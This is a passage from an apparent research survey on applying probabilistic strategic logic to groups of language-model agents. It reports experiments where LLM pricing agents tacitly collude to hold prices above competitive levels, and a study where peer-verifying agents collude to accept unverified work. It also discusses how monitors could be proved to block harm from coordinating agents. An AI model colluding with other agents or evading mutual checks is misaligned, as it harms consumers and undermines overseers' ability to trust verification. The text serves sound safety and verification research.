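Here, an AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as calling a tool, sending a message or setting a price. Groups of these agents fit PATL's definitions well because they act at the same time, see different things and choose partly at random, but very little published work applies strategic logics to them.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only two verify systems with several agents, and neither uses ATL. One models a team of factory robots as a single automaton, and the other treats the language model as an unpredictable part of one finite-state machine.

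Other work has the same gap. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 30 temporal-logic properties, such as safety, liveness and fairness. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses PRISM to calculate probabilities for the output of a single model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that connects strategic logics to the negotiation protocols of language-model agents, and only checks each message as the agents send it.

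Researchers more often use language models to help with the logic. Aruta and colleagues use one to propose strategies, and *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses one to turn plain-language requirements into ATL and ATL* formulas for the VITAMIN model checker. Translation is a weak point, because a proof about the wrong formula gives false assurance. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, at most 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

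### Evidence that pricing agents act jointly

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides how groups of AI agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Some of the best controlled evidence on collusion comes from simulated markets, where economists can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices as benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller gains by changing its price alone, while the monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit.

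*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learn to set prices by trial and error, using Q-learning. Without communicating, the agents learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with two GPT-4 agents. Each agent was told only to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and saw both firms' past prices but not the demand formula. The experiment was run 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 periods per run, and prices typically ended above the competitive level. Replacing an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding price wars raised its next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

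Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning agent | 2% to 8% |

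The number of sellers is not decisive, however. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers using each provider's cheapest model, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each mix of models. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Any seller could have gained by undercutting the others. If one cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs, its profit for that period would rise from 0.20 to 0.34, and each of the others' would fall to 0.08.

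Sometimes only some firms in a market restrict their output. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by language models chose how much to produce. The four largest produced less than the competitive amount, while the smallest produced more and still profited from the high prices.

These experiments record what agents did against particular rivals, which can be very different from what PATL formulas describe, namely what the agents could force against any rival.

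### Two pricing agents and a rival

Suppose AI agents 1 and 2 set prices for two shops, and seller 3 is their rival. The claim that the two agents can keep the price above p forever with probability at least d is

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩≥d G above,

where *above* is true when the price is above p.

Whether the formula is true depends on which price it refers to. If it refers to the agents' own prices, it is true even for d = 1, because the agents can choose never to lower them. If it refers to the lowest price in the market, it is false for every d > 0, provided the rival can charge p or less. The average price that customers pay, which both sides influence, is a more interesting choice.

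In the markets of Fish and colleagues and of Lee, a seller with price x makes sales in proportion to e⁻⁴ˣ. (This sets aside the scaling of the currency.) If agents 1 and 2 both charge x and the rival charges r, the average price paid is

A = (2x·e⁻⁴ˣ + r·e⁻⁴ʳ) / (2e⁻⁴ˣ + e⁻⁴ʳ).

Suppose the rival never sells below cost, and chance fixes its cost before trading begins, at 1.2 with probability 0.7 and at 1 with probability 0.3. Let p be 1.25.

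- If the rival's cost is 1.2, the agents can both charge 1.57. The average price is then at least 1.31, whatever the rival does.
- If the rival's cost is 1, it can charge exactly 1. The agents then do best by charging about 1.37, which gives an average of only 1.12.

The formula is therefore true for d = 0.7 and false for any higher d. The strategy "always charge 1.57" needs no memory, randomness or information about the rival.

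If all three sellers have a cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.37. The two agents cannot force the average price even that high, because a hostile rival can hold it to 1.12. Similarly, three of Lee's four sellers could not have forced an average above about 1.15 against a hostile fourth, although the competitive price there was 1.33. Prices rose in the experiments because every seller was trying to make a profit. PATL assumes nothing about the opponents' goals, so a rival may sell at cost forever.

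A modeller who wants a profit-seeking rival can build its pricing rule into the transition probabilities, so that agents 1 and 2 face only chance. This would suit one of the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, where the Q-learning rival was frozen. The modeller could instead ask for a Nash equilibrium in Probabilistic Strategy Logic, but model checking for that logic is undecidable in general.

### What the agents see, remember and share

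In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, all prices are public and demand follows a fixed formula, so that formula is the only thing about the market the agents don't know. If there are finitely many possible formulas and prices, this is a game with public actions, like poker, and model checking ATL* is decidable even for agents with perfect recall.

If some agents cannot see some prices, the problem is no longer in this class. Partners with perfect recall may then see different things, as in the tape game, and model checking is undecidable in general. Random demand creates a separate difficulty because a seller whose sales fall cannot tell low demand from a secret price cut. The seller must therefore track probabilities, like the agent with the unseen lamp, and the threshold problem is undecidable in general even for one such agent.

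But language-model agents do not have perfect recall. Between calls, they keep only what the surrounding program puts back into their input. Lee's agents see the last 20 rounds and two notes of at most 40 words each. If prices run from 0.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.01, the 80 prices they see have 501⁸⁰ possible combinations, or about 10²¹⁶. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the notes multiply this by about 10³²⁰. An agent that can write to one gigabyte of files has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible memories.

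Each agent has finitely many memory states, so the results for bounded memory apply. For deterministic strategies, model checking is in Δ₂ᴾ in the size of a model that includes every memory state, but with 10⁵³⁶ memory states per agent, that model is too large to write down.

The agents also choose the words of their notes partly at random, and their opponents cannot see the result. This is randomised memory, and checking even a given strategy that uses it can be undecidable. The model should therefore let the opponents see the notes. This makes the opponents stronger, so a strategy that succeeds in the model also succeeds when the notes are hidden.

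Agents run by different companies normally randomize separately, like the robots without a shared coin, so the threshold problem is NP-hard even if everyone sees the whole state. The agents cannot use past prices in place of a shared coin, because the rival sees those prices too.

In practice, the 0.7 in the example would be an estimate. If it might be off by 0.05, the agents can guarantee only 0.65. The loss is small because this chance event happens only once. A tiny chance each week that the price collapses would reduce the guarantee to 0, as with the river. In any finite model, agents with finite memory can keep the price up forever with positive probability only if they have some chance of reaching a situation from which the price can never fall.

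What the agents see and remember also changes how they behave. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally chose a probability distribution over prices.

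### "Undecidable, so nobody can verify AI coalitions"

Dantas and colleagues come close to this inference. They note that ATL is undecidable for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall, and call this combination "the realistic case for LLM agents" because LLM agents do not see each other's internal reasoning.

An agent has imperfect information in this sense when part of the state is hidden from it, such as a price or a level of demand. Hidden reasoning is not enough, because an agent's reasoning belongs to its strategy, and PATL never assumes that agents see each other's strategies. Perfect recall is unrealistic, since every agent's memory is finite.

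Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every model in a class, but it does not rule out settling a particular case. The pricing example took a few lines of calculation, and its answer holds for agents with perfect recall, private information and random strategies.

Finite memory restores decidability only if the verifier fixes a limit in advance, as with the tape game, and a limit of 10⁵³⁶ memory states is of little practical help. The main obstacles to verifying AI coalitions are the size of the models and the difficulty of making them accurate.

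### "No memoryless strategy exists, so the coalition cannot do it"

Suppose a marketplace suspends any seller that charges a high price two weeks in a row. Agents 1 and 2 are sellers who want to avoid suspension while making sure that each week at least one of them charges the high price. They must take turns, because if both charge it one week, neither can charge it the next.

Suppose also that neither agent sees any past prices. If both follow fixed memoryless rules, they fail by the second week. If they randomise, charging the high price with probabilities x and y, they complete any given pair of turns with probability x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so they continue forever with probability 0. But if each agent can keep a one-word note of what it did last week, they can alternate forever with probability 1.

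The general rule follows from the definition of ability. For a class K of coalition strategies, let v(K) be the highest probability the coalition can guarantee, or approach, with strategies from K. If K is part of a larger class K′, then

v(K) ≤ v(K′),

because every strategy in K is still available in K′. A strategy found in a small class therefore proves ability for agents that remember more, see more or share their randomness. Finding none proves inability only for that class and smaller ones. The opponents must be the same in both cases, since a strategy that beats a forgetful rival may fail against one that remembers. The rule also reverses for a negated formula such as ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ, which may be true of forgetful agents and false of agents with notes.

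An experiment outside pricing suggests that partial memory may be enough to sustain collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono 2026) studied pairs of agents that were supposed to verify each other's work but were rewarded for accepting it. Once a pair had begun to accept unverified work, wiping the agents' memory stopped them in every case, but they often continued if they kept part of it. A safety case that assumes agents are forgetful must therefore account for every file, log and shared record the agents can read.

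### What this means for safety claims

A proof that AI agents cannot do something harmful has to assume that they have more power than they really have. Failing to find a simple strategy is not enough. In the pricing example, a rival that charges 1 holds the average price to 1.12, no matter how much the two agents remember or how well they coordinate. The argument does not depend on the language model, so it would still hold if a more capable model replaced it.

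However, ¬⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩>d ψ guarantees only that a suitable response exists. The other parties may not know which response is needed, or may not want to use it. For example, a rival could stop the price from rising by selling at cost, but it probably wouldn't want to give up its profit.

A stronger safety claim puts the trusted part of the system in the coalition and all the AI agents among the opponents:

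⟨⟨monitor⟩⟩≥0.99 G ¬harm.

PATL does not restrict the opponents, so a positive answer holds against AI agents with any amount of memory and any degree of coordination. If the monitor is limited to fixed rules, checking such a formula is in NP. A monitor with more memory might succeed where no fixed rules work, so this limit could lead to rejecting a safe system, but not to approving a dangerous one.

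The guarantee covers only actions that the model includes, so it does not cover what the agents do with a communication channel or tool that the modeller left out. Experiments can reveal such omissions but cannot rule them out. Even for a fixed set-up, an outcome that never occurs in 20 independent runs could have a probability of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.
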